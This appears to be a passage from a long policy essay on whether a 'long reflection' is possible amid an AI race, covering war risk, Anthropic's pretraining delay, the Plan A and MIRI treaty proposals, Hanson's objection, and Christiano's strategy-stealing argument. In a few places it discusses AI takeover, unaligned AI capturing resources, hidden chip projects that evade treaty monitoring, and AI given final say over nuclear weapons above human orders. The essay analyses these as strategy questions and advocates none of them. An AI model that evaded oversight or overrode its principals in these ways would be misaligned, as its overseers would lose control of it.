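Aligning AI would not reduce the danger of war. A nuclear-armed state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centers and chip factories before the rival finished its project. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without seriously risking war: its rival has not noticed what superintelligence would mean, the state keeps its progress secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race. They find the first inconsistent with the reason for racing and the second unlikely. The third requires a race so close that neither side can spare time for reflection.

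Rivals might be even more likely to attack a developer if they were confident its AI would be aligned. A rival who expected the developer to lose control could hope that the project would fail, but a system that obeys its owner is a more dependable weapon. Fear of such an attack is a reason not to begin a project. Once the project is under way, it is also a reason to finish quickly and quietly, because rivals would have to attack before the developer's advantage was complete. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, both the motive for attack and much of the military motive for racing become weaker.

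Concentration of power differs from the other dangers of a race because the people who decide whether to race may gain from it. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a successful coup far more likely. They suggest that such a system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, which intent alignment alone does not ensure.

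Katzke and Futerman count the loss of liberal democracy as a cost to the state, and it is a cost to the state's citizens. But a president, general or chief executive who expected to be in control might not see it as a cost, and an autocrat has no liberal democracy to lose. So although this danger gives a society an excellent reason to wait, its leaders may deploy anyway.

### Armed forces, companies, treasuries and patients

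The payoff A in RAND's game combines several motives, and they would respond differently to a proposal to wait.

Military planners fear what a rival might do with a lead, even if they don't want to attack anyone. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) ordered each of its services, commands and agencies to name, within 30 days, at least three projects to follow closely behind its leading AI projects. The leaders of those projects must demonstrate progress every month. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memo's reasoning that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department has thus already decided not to let doubts about alignment slow it down. Better alignment would give it even less reason to wait, because it would ease those doubts while the department still had rivals to fear.

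Companies fear losing customers, staff and investors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Two months later, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia had disagreed two days earlier.

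The companies' behavior looks like a coordination game because they say they would slow down together, but none will stop alone. They risk little by agreeing publicly, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would do. Most of the reasons they give for slowing down are dangers that alignment and better safeguards would reduce. An executive who wants to slow down because AI might escape control has no obvious reason to stay slow once that danger is gone.

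Competition can also push companies toward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to stay ahead so that it can set an example also leads others to race. Recruits may well reward safety practices, but it is much less clear that they would reward a company that earned nothing during a period of philosophical reflection.

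Governments might deploy AI early because they need money. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. If governments collected a quarter of that in tax, they would have roughly $4–6 trillion more each year for pensions, debt and defense. Finance ministers have to fund these within a few years, while the benefits of a better-considered future might take centuries to arrive. Governments could also become more dependent on AI revenue as AI use grows. If AI replaced many workers, wage tax revenue would fall, and governments would come to rely on taxing the AI companies they might later want to restrain.

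*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an economic model of a pause in science to weigh the gains in health and income from a year of science against the danger from new technology. On the model's scale, a year of science is worth 331 if there is no such danger, 227 at the level that domain experts forecast (0.0385% a year), and zero at 0.132%. Below 0.132%, a pause in the model would lose more than it saves, and the net loss grows as the danger falls.

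The paper also considers a pause that comes too late to postpone the danger. Such a pause gives up the benefits of science without preventing any of the danger, so the value of a year of science stays positive however great the danger is. At the experts' level of risk, that value is 305. A country that pauses alone while its rivals continue is in much the same position.

The remaining pressure comes from people who are ill now, and it is the hardest to dismiss because it is not selfish. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that compared radiologists who used AI with pairs of radiologists who did not. The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the others, or 67 more for every 1,000 women with breast cancer. They raised no more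 false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if his forecast is anywhere near right, a ten-year delay could lead to hundreds of millions of preventable deaths. He writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even without AI, approving drugs in the United States one year sooner would be worth more than $10 trillion, according to an estimate reported in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* (Macias, 2026).

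People who died during the reflection would lose everything they had left, and MacAskill's argument that a million years is a tiny fraction of the time available does not address that loss. Someone who gives great weight to the trillions of people who may live later can still accept it, but someone who thinks obligations to people now alive come first probably can't.

Society need not withhold a mammography tool during a long reflection, because Ord's version allows ordinary progress to continue. Society could use AI freely in medicine and keep it out of weapons and space settlement, but that separation is hard to maintain with general-purpose systems. Katzke and Futerman observe that the civilian and military applications of these systems are nearly indistinguishable. An AI that can design a drug can probably help to design a pathogen, and a company that sells cures can spend the proceeds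 on more data centers. The humanitarian case supports some deployment, and the other three pressures then determine how far it goes.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had prompted the delay, and he said the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic kept selling its existing models. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

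Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than 6–12 months. By that measure, Anthropic risked a good part of its lead by pausing.

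The effect on when dangerous AI arrives looks far smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which implies that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues while pretraining is delayed, so most of the six weeks is not lost.

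The waiting period would cause a longer delay if Anthropic maintained it throughout a period of rapid AI progress. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

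| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks (automated AI research), 4 weeks (white-collar work), 37 days (superintelligence) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days (superintelligence) |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months (automated AI research), 3.5–5 months (white-collar work) |

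Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains so little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from one group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But even if the estimates were too low by a factor of ten, the training delay would gain less than five weeks. Amodei hopes pacing will provide "an extra year or two", and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

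Anthropic's delay is good evidence that a company acting alone can give up a noticeable part of its lead and barely change when the technology arrives. It is weaker evidence of how much a company will sacrifice. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. Investors also do not seem to have minded the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company's shares, listed for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

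Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argues similarly that a careful company should not drop out if the odds of a good outcome are about 80% when it leads and 60% when anyone else does.

None of this transfers directly to a world with aligned superintelligence. Anthropic delayed a training run to improve alignment and security, and a developer that had solved alignment would no longer need to delay for the first of these. It would also have one less reason to hurry, since a careless rival would no longer threaten everyone with an out-of-control system. The remaining reasons to hurry would be the contest over who holds power, the revenue and the cures. The developer might also be able to delay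 for longer. Anthropic's competitors are a few months behind, but a developer with a lead of several years could wait a year and still be ahead.

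## Could an agreement slow the race enough to leave time?

A company that slows down alone changes little, so competitors who want more time have to slow down together. Christiano has pointed out that a complete pause would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that could give one party an advantage later. Otherwise a country that spent the pause building power stations and chip factories would come out stronger than one that spent it reflecting. A pause broad enough to prevent that would affect most ordinary economic activity.

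Two detailed proposals are much narrower. Both would hold back superintelligence while leaving people free to use the AI they already have.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China control AI development jointly, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group published it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the plan with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

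Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the plan's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* that China might sign because it shares American worries about disruption and existential risk. He adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, relays a less hopeful view, that China might accept equality but not a deal that confirms American superiority, and that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both claims are right, there may be no terms that both governments would accept.

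The deal starts with advanced AI chips, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The two governments would send all new chips to licensed data centers. They would trace existing chips, largely through sales records, and move them to sites that the other side's auditors could inspect. Alexander reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop, and Kokotajlo expects it to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

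Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their research, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Model weights and customers' conversations would stay private. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous practices, and companies would gain less from new algorithms because rivals could read about them. Each country would regulate its own companies, but the two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it once AI was about as good as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. Kokotajlo says this halt could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

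A government could cheat by hiding chips before the deal began. The AI Futures Project estimates, as quoted by a reader of its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. One of the authors, replying to a comment on Mowshowitz's post, says such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The author puts its chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

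The group concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile at such odds. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that slowing the United States may be a goal in itself, so China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project never succeeded. The objection seems right but incomplete, because China would slow down too.

Open collapse is a much larger danger than secret success. The same author gives the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading by 2040. If it began in 2029 and the risk of collapse stayed constant, it would have about a 15% chance of lasting 30 years and a 0.2% chance of lasting a century, the low end of what Ord had in mind for the long reflection. The risk might fall over time, however. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a mostly favorable review, predicts that agreements will become more stable if reliable lie detectors arrive, and puts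 the chance that they arrive in time at about 70%.

Alexander argues against going more slowly because an agreement could collapse. The American–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Someone could also use hidden chips to build a dangerous military AI in somewhat more than a decade, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous models on modest hardware. He thinks a delay could therefore last decades, but not centuries.

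### If the deal collapses

Plan A would hold back software while allowing computing power to grow, on the view that larger models built by familiar methods are easier to keep safe. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous the later it comes. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The project has also published a central estimate of six, with a range of 3.5 to 8.

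| Deal collapses in | Computing power relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion relative to 2030 (factor of 5) | Same, with factors of 3.5–8 | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 (factor of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 12–64 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | 150–4,100 times | Less than a day |

One proposal would let each country destroy the other's computers. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working unless the rival country kept sending coded permission. If one country caught the other cheating, it would stop sending permission and bomb the data centers.

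Davidson doubts that an agreement would slow the race enough. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, China would lose its own data centers in return, and both countries would have to destroy most of their robots and factories to prevent quick rebuilding. China would also end up further behind, with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of half. It would retaliate only if it were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion risked an AI takeover.

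*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the danger will depend less on the speed of the intelligence explosion than on how well people understand alignment when it starts. That understanding should improve while the deal lasts. This is a fair reply to concerns about takeover, but it is less helpful to someone who wanted the time for reflection, since an explosion lasting two weeks would end the reflection whether or not the AI was aligned.

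A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. Rebuilding would take 10–20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again if the deal failed. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though a hidden project would then confer a larger advantage. But the computing power that makes a collapse of the deal dangerous would also run the AI assistants, so during the safest pause, people would have to reflect largely without them.

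### A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt progress much earlier, before anyone had built AI that could automate AI research. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers superintelligence built by current methods likely to kill everyone.

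The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

A limit on training alone would weaken over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. The research ban is probably harder to enforce than the training limit, because inspectors can't detect an idea by tracing its power supply, as they can with a data center.

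Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips by combining sales records, electricity data and short-notice inspections. Governments would track new chips from the factory and monitor how their owners used them, starting with whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, export controls and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

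The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and having few decision-makers would make the rules easier to change. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

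### What would survive the arrival of aligned AI

Both proposals are meant for the years before anyone knows how to align superintelligence, and the motive for both would weaken once someone did. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and instability between great powers, so governments might still want to extend it. Plan A's threat of mutual destruction would be harder to maintain, because a country that no longer feared an AI takeover would have little reason to wreck its own economy in response to a rival's cheating.

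The inspection system would be more useful, because governments would already have a register of chips, inspectors inside each other's data centers and some experience of catching violations. Aligned AI could improve the system, for example by auditing a site without revealing its secrets, but it could also help cheaters look for gaps.

However, once AI is aligned, the danger shifts from training more capable models to using them. The treaty's inspectors would be looking for training, and the treaty deliberately allows the use of existing models. An agreement to protect a long reflection would have to police uses, and civilian uses are hard to tell from military ones when both can run on the same model.

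Plan A comes closer, because it would also cap the production of robots and confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones. But it doesn't settle whether the two countries should agree to limit AI superweapons, which the AI Futures Project lists as an unsolved question. If they did agree, a country that secretly built the weapons might gain a military advantage, but an arms race without limits might destroy the planet.

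Plan A relies on AI to keep the peace after alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that their systems are aligned, they give AI final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, while human leaders continue to make policy. Alexander thinks there would then be little danger in waiting until 2100 for superintelligence, if the AI advised waiting. This is an attractive answer to the problem of decaying treaties. But an AI that refuses a president's order to launch is no longer merely intent-aligned, so people would first have to agree which principles it should put above its orders. Giving AI this power would also be very hard to reverse, and people would be doing it before they had finished the reflection it was meant to protect.

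### How slow is the slowdown?

Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario still allows fast growth. The participating countries limit growth to one doubling a year, and American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and the rest live on a generous dividend paid out of the new wealth.

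Seven years of 80% annual growth would make the economy about 61 times as large. At 3% a year, that would take about 140 years. The 80% forecast may well be too high, and *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts 30–60% a year instead. Even at 30%, the economy would grow as much in seven years as it would in about 60 years at 3%.

Plan A does best at removing the penalty for slowness. Alexander justifies its caps on growth by noting that if the American economy grew 150% a year and the Chinese one 100%, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years, starting from parity. Shared limits prevent that, and published research lets other countries catch up. But the deal would make it safe only to slow down to the cap, not to stop and think. A country that kept to 3% growth while its partners grew 80% a year would be about one-fiftieth the size of each partner after seven years, if they had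 all started equal.

The agreement would do less to relieve time pressure. The signatories could extend the halt in the mid-2030s for as long as alignment required, but the plan is to finish within a decade or two because the deal is expected to weaken. Reflection on what values aligned AI should have would have to fit into the same period. If people had not agreed by the time the technical work was finished, they would be under pressure to settle for what they had. That pressure would ease only after the handover, if it worked.

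Plan A falls furthest short in preserving options. It is designed to make progress reversible, but only the hardware can be reversed. Destroying data centers would not restore the jobs, institutions and beliefs of 2030. Kokotajlo expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037, and many ideologies to give way to new ones, some of them based on ideas that AI discovered. He points out that society would change less than the economic figures suggest because people would still think at human speed, but he still expects the period to feel like one of very rapid change. The people who completed the reflection might hold quite different values from those who began it, partly because of arguments they had heard and partly because they had lived through an upheaval.

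The treaty would leave more time for reflection, because it would freeze AI at roughly its present level. Even so, Kokotajlo thinks today's AI would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson considers the whole project misguided, and he made his argument in 2021, before anyone had proposed either agreement. He observes that people in different places and years make many similar small, local choices because they share expectations and desires. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive, even if it remained possible in principle. Cars, for example, reshaped cities without anyone voting for it. Millions of people bought one, shops and employers moved to where drivers could park, and undoing the result would now mean rebuilding the suburbs.

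Hanson argues that this kind of irreversible change is quite common and far harder to prevent than a nuclear war or a pandemic. Governments can watch for those because they are exceptional events, but to stop irreversible change for centuries, an authority would have to supervise ordinary choices all over the world. He concludes that such intrusive coordination would deserve the name "world government".

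Such a regime might also never end, which would eliminate nearly all the options it was designed to preserve for humanity. If the authorities allowed only the changes that philosophical discussion required, people would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the reflection took a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it from ending.

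Felix Stocker, a critic whom Hanson quotes, reaches a similar conclusion from people's incentives. Many individuals and groups would have to sacrifice short-term gains, and he thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them from following their rational self-interest. He also doubts that people could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum", and asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project.

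Ord asked for less than the regime that Hanson and Stocker describe. He worries that a world government could bring about global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and he would prefer "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that stops one or two countries from endangering everyone. He would also allow ordinary progress. These positions answer much of the charge of authoritarianism but not the point about correlated choices, because Hanson thinks ordinary progress itself becomes irreversible. AI strengthens Hanson's point, since at Plan A's rate of growth an economy would expand as much in 18 months as it used to in 30 years.

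The danger of a permanent regime depends on the voting rule. If ending the reflection required every party's consent, any party could prolong it, as Hanson fears. If renewing it required every party's consent, any party could end it, so it would last only as long as the least patient party wanted. A fixed end date would avoid both vetoes but could encourage parties to defect as the date approached. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) complains that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no decision procedures. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case. That may be realistic for safety rules, but it is a weak basis for deciding when humanity has thought enough.

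Hanson does concede that people might slow change in a few areas for limited times to consider especially important decisions. This is closer to Ord's position than the essay's tone suggests. Governments could plausibly agree not to settle other star systems for 50 years, since few actors could launch such a mission and others would probably notice. It would be much harder for them to slow a change that results from millions of purchases, such as people coming to rely on AI advisers for their opinions. Agreements could therefore keep some important choices from being rushed, but they probably couldn't protect the general conditions under which people reflect.

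### The talks after Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI safety, but not the pace of AI development. President Trump and President Xi discussed guardrails earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

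Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into what it meant. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

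An agreement on human involvement would address one of the worst dangers of military AI, but it would not slow anyone down. A general who approves a plan that AI produced in seconds would still satisfy it. None of these reported commitments limits training, computing power or deployment, and none gives either side a right to inspect the other's data centers.

Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's position does not rule out something like Plan A, because a deal between two governments need not be global regulation. The dispute over chips is a more immediate obstacle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*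 (Ng, 2026) describes the arguments about AI chips and export controls as unresolved. Plan A would have the two countries manage the world's chip supply together, but Washington tightened its restrictions on selling chips to China only days before the summit.

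## Could AI do the competing while people deliberate?

If governments cannot agree to slow the race, people might let it continue but prevent it from affecting the outcome of their deliberation. Christiano proposed this in 2021 and called it "decoupling". By deliberation he means everything people do to work out what they want, including learning about the world and resolving their disagreements. Competition includes making money, building infrastructure, political maneuvering and war.

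Christiano wants to separate competition from deliberation because they reward different habits. Competition pushes people to get good at winning, to let whichever AI is available first make their decisions, and to adopt whichever ideologies spread best. When people deliberate, they can wait to adopt a view until they really believe it, and let an AI make a decision only when they trust its judgment more than their own.

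### Alice, Bob and their AI systems

Christiano gives the example of two rivals, Alice and Bob. Without AI, they could compete now and deliberate once the competition is over. This works only in part, because years of competition would change them both. Someone who has fought for market share for thirty years will probably think differently about what wealth is for than she did at the start.

With intent-aligned AI, Alice and Bob can each delegate the work of earning money, striking deals and defending what they own. Their AI systems also protect them from harm caused by the competition. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob think, talk and live their lives. Once they have a clearer idea of what they want, they tell the AI systems how to use the influence the systems have built up for them. Leaving the competition might put them at a disadvantage at first, while human skill still matters. Eventually,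 they could contribute so little compared with their AI systems that they would lose almost nothing by staying out.

Suppose Alice starts with 40% of the pair's resources and Bob with 60%. If their AI systems are equally good, both might be a thousand times richer after ten years and still hold the same shares. Neither would have had to stop deliberating to keep up.

Decoupling requires only that competition not affect the result of deliberation. Pausing competition is one way to do this, because deliberation finishes before competition starts. Christiano doesn't dismiss pausing, but he considers it so ambitious and uncertain that people probably want a stopgap. Delegating competition to AI lets both go on at once.

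The choice between decoupling and a pause would be political. Many kinds of pause would lower the value of AI and of military strength, so a country that leads in both would have reason to prefer decoupling, and a weaker one might prefer a pause. Christiano expects any version of decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense. People who only want something from Earth to spread through the universe would gain if decoupling failed, because unchecked competition already pushes toward that.

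He thinks explosive growth is likely within 50 to 100 years, and possibly much sooner, but he imagines many people alive today continuing to live recognizable lives through it. They would accept cures for hunger and disease, and would change themselves slowly and carefully. He regards this slow community as the main thread of the human story, because its conclusions would eventually determine what all the accumulated resources were used for. Its conclusions can determine this only if the community still controls a good share of the resources when it reaches them.

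### The argument from symmetry

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) asks what would happen if unaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and humans controlled the other 99%. One might hope that humans would eventually decide how to use at least 99% of the universe's resources. The argument for this hope comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a theorem about an abstract contest for shares of a prize.

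In Taylor's game, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules then divide the prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The division may also depend on some fact about the environment that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, which means that the rules treat all players alike, so if two players swapped actions they would also swap shares. Taylor proves the following for any whole number k greater than 1:

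If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the other players' policies, it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

In the 99% case, k is 100, so the humans divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's group. Each human group chooses its actions at random, independently of the rest, using the same probabilities as the AI's group. Nothing in the rules now distinguishes the 100 groups, so they all have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to 100%, the AI can expect 1% and the humans 99%.

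The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players is too small for the k = 3 version of the theorem, so it can count on only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post found games in which coalitions of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half, so no stronger guarantee holds in general. Minorities have no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a symmetric game in which players name a number and those who name the most popular one split the prize, so a majority that secretly picks a number at random will take nearly everything.

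Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption extends the idea from Taylor's game to the real world. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money, factories and computing power but not with a galaxy already turned into paperclips. People can therefore collect flexible influence before they know what they want, which a long reflection requires.

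The strategy-stealing assumption is named after a proof technique in game theory, and it doesn't require copying a rival or even watching one. Christiano claims only that an equally good strategy exists. An aligned AI could find it with the same planning methods that an unaligned AI would use. It could then run the same kind of business and pay the profits to its owner. The exception is strategies that rely on help from like-minded people, which a majority can match because it has more potential helpers, but a minority may be unable to.

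Taylor adds a difficulty that her theorem leaves out. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, so a landlocked country cannot copy a port's trading strategy. It would have to copy the port's general method of turning circumstances into wealth, and Taylor says it is not obvious how to do that.

### Slow deliberators against fast actors

Christiano's post is about humans competing with unaligned AI. In a long reflection, the competitors would all be groups of people with aligned AI. Some would deliberate, while others would already know what they wanted, or not care, and use their AI at once. Decoupling would then depend on an adapted version of the post's assumption, that a deliberating group can match whatever a fast actor of similar size does to gain long-run influence, without committing to any particular use of the gains.

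Christiano considers misaligned AI the most important way for his assumption to fail, and the adapted version largely avoids that failure if everyone's AI is aligned. But the deliberators might well be a minority, in which case Taylor's theorem would not protect them. They would also behave differently from their rivals, because deliberating means waiting.

People who take time to deliberate become poorer relative to others only if deliberating slows the growth of their resources. As Forethought points out, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate.

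Suppose that their rivals' resources grow at a continuous rate g and the deliberators' at g − d, so that d is the yearly penalty for deliberating. After T years,

deliberators' resources ÷ rivals' resources = starting ratio × e^(−dT)

The general growth rate g cancels out. If the deliberators start with a share s of all resources, their share after T years is

s·e^(−dT) ÷ (s·e^(−dT) + 1 − s)

A penalty of one percentage point a year for a century, or ten points a year for a decade, makes dT equal to 1 and reduces a half share to about 27%.

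| Total penalty (dT) | Starting share 99% | Starting share 50% | Starting share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 47.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 37.8% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 26.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Deliberators can grow more slowly than others with little risk if they hold a very large majority of the world's resources. If they held 99%, dT would have to reach about 4.6 before the fast actors caught up. Deliberation is much riskier for a single country or company, because everyone else can outgrow it.

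No constant penalty is safe if growth continues for long enough. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, compares an investor who doubles her money every year with one who triples it. If both start with $50, the slower investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten years, and her share keeps shrinking toward zero. If exponential growth lasted a million years, reflecting for that whole time would require a penalty below one ten-thousandth of a percentage point a year. But such growth could not last nearly that long. Once everyone had reached the limits of technology and available resources, relative positions might change much less. T would then be the length of the rapid growth period, and people could go on reflecting afterward without losing much more of their share.

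Even a brief penalty could do lasting damage if larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, as they do in Forethought's formula. Deliberators who had fallen to 27% would keep losing ground after they stopped deliberating, because their smaller economy would grow more slowly.

### Why deliberators might grow more slowly

Christiano lists eleven ways in which his assumption could fail. A comment on the post traces most of them to three causes: people want things other than long-run influence, some goals make it easier to gain influence, and the contest is not really over a fixed prize. The first cause accounts for much of the growth penalty.

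People want to stay in charge of their AI, and approving its decisions takes time. Suppose that AI-run industry can double in size every 12 months, but a deliberating group takes an extra month to approve each round of expansion, so its industry doubles every 13 months. If the group and a rival that doesn't wait each start with half of all industry, the group's share falls to 37% after ten years.

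The same month of delay matters far more if industry can double every month. The deliberators' industry would double only every two months, and their share would fall from half to 1.5% within a year. Faster machines don't make people decide faster. To keep up, the deliberators would have to approve general policies in advance and let the AI carry them out, or review each expansion while the previous one was still under construction.

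People also spend money on comfort and safety. In Christiano's version, unaligned AI spends everything on future influence while humans spend only a tenth of what they have on it, so the AI's share rises from 1% to about 10%. He regards this as a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing savers.

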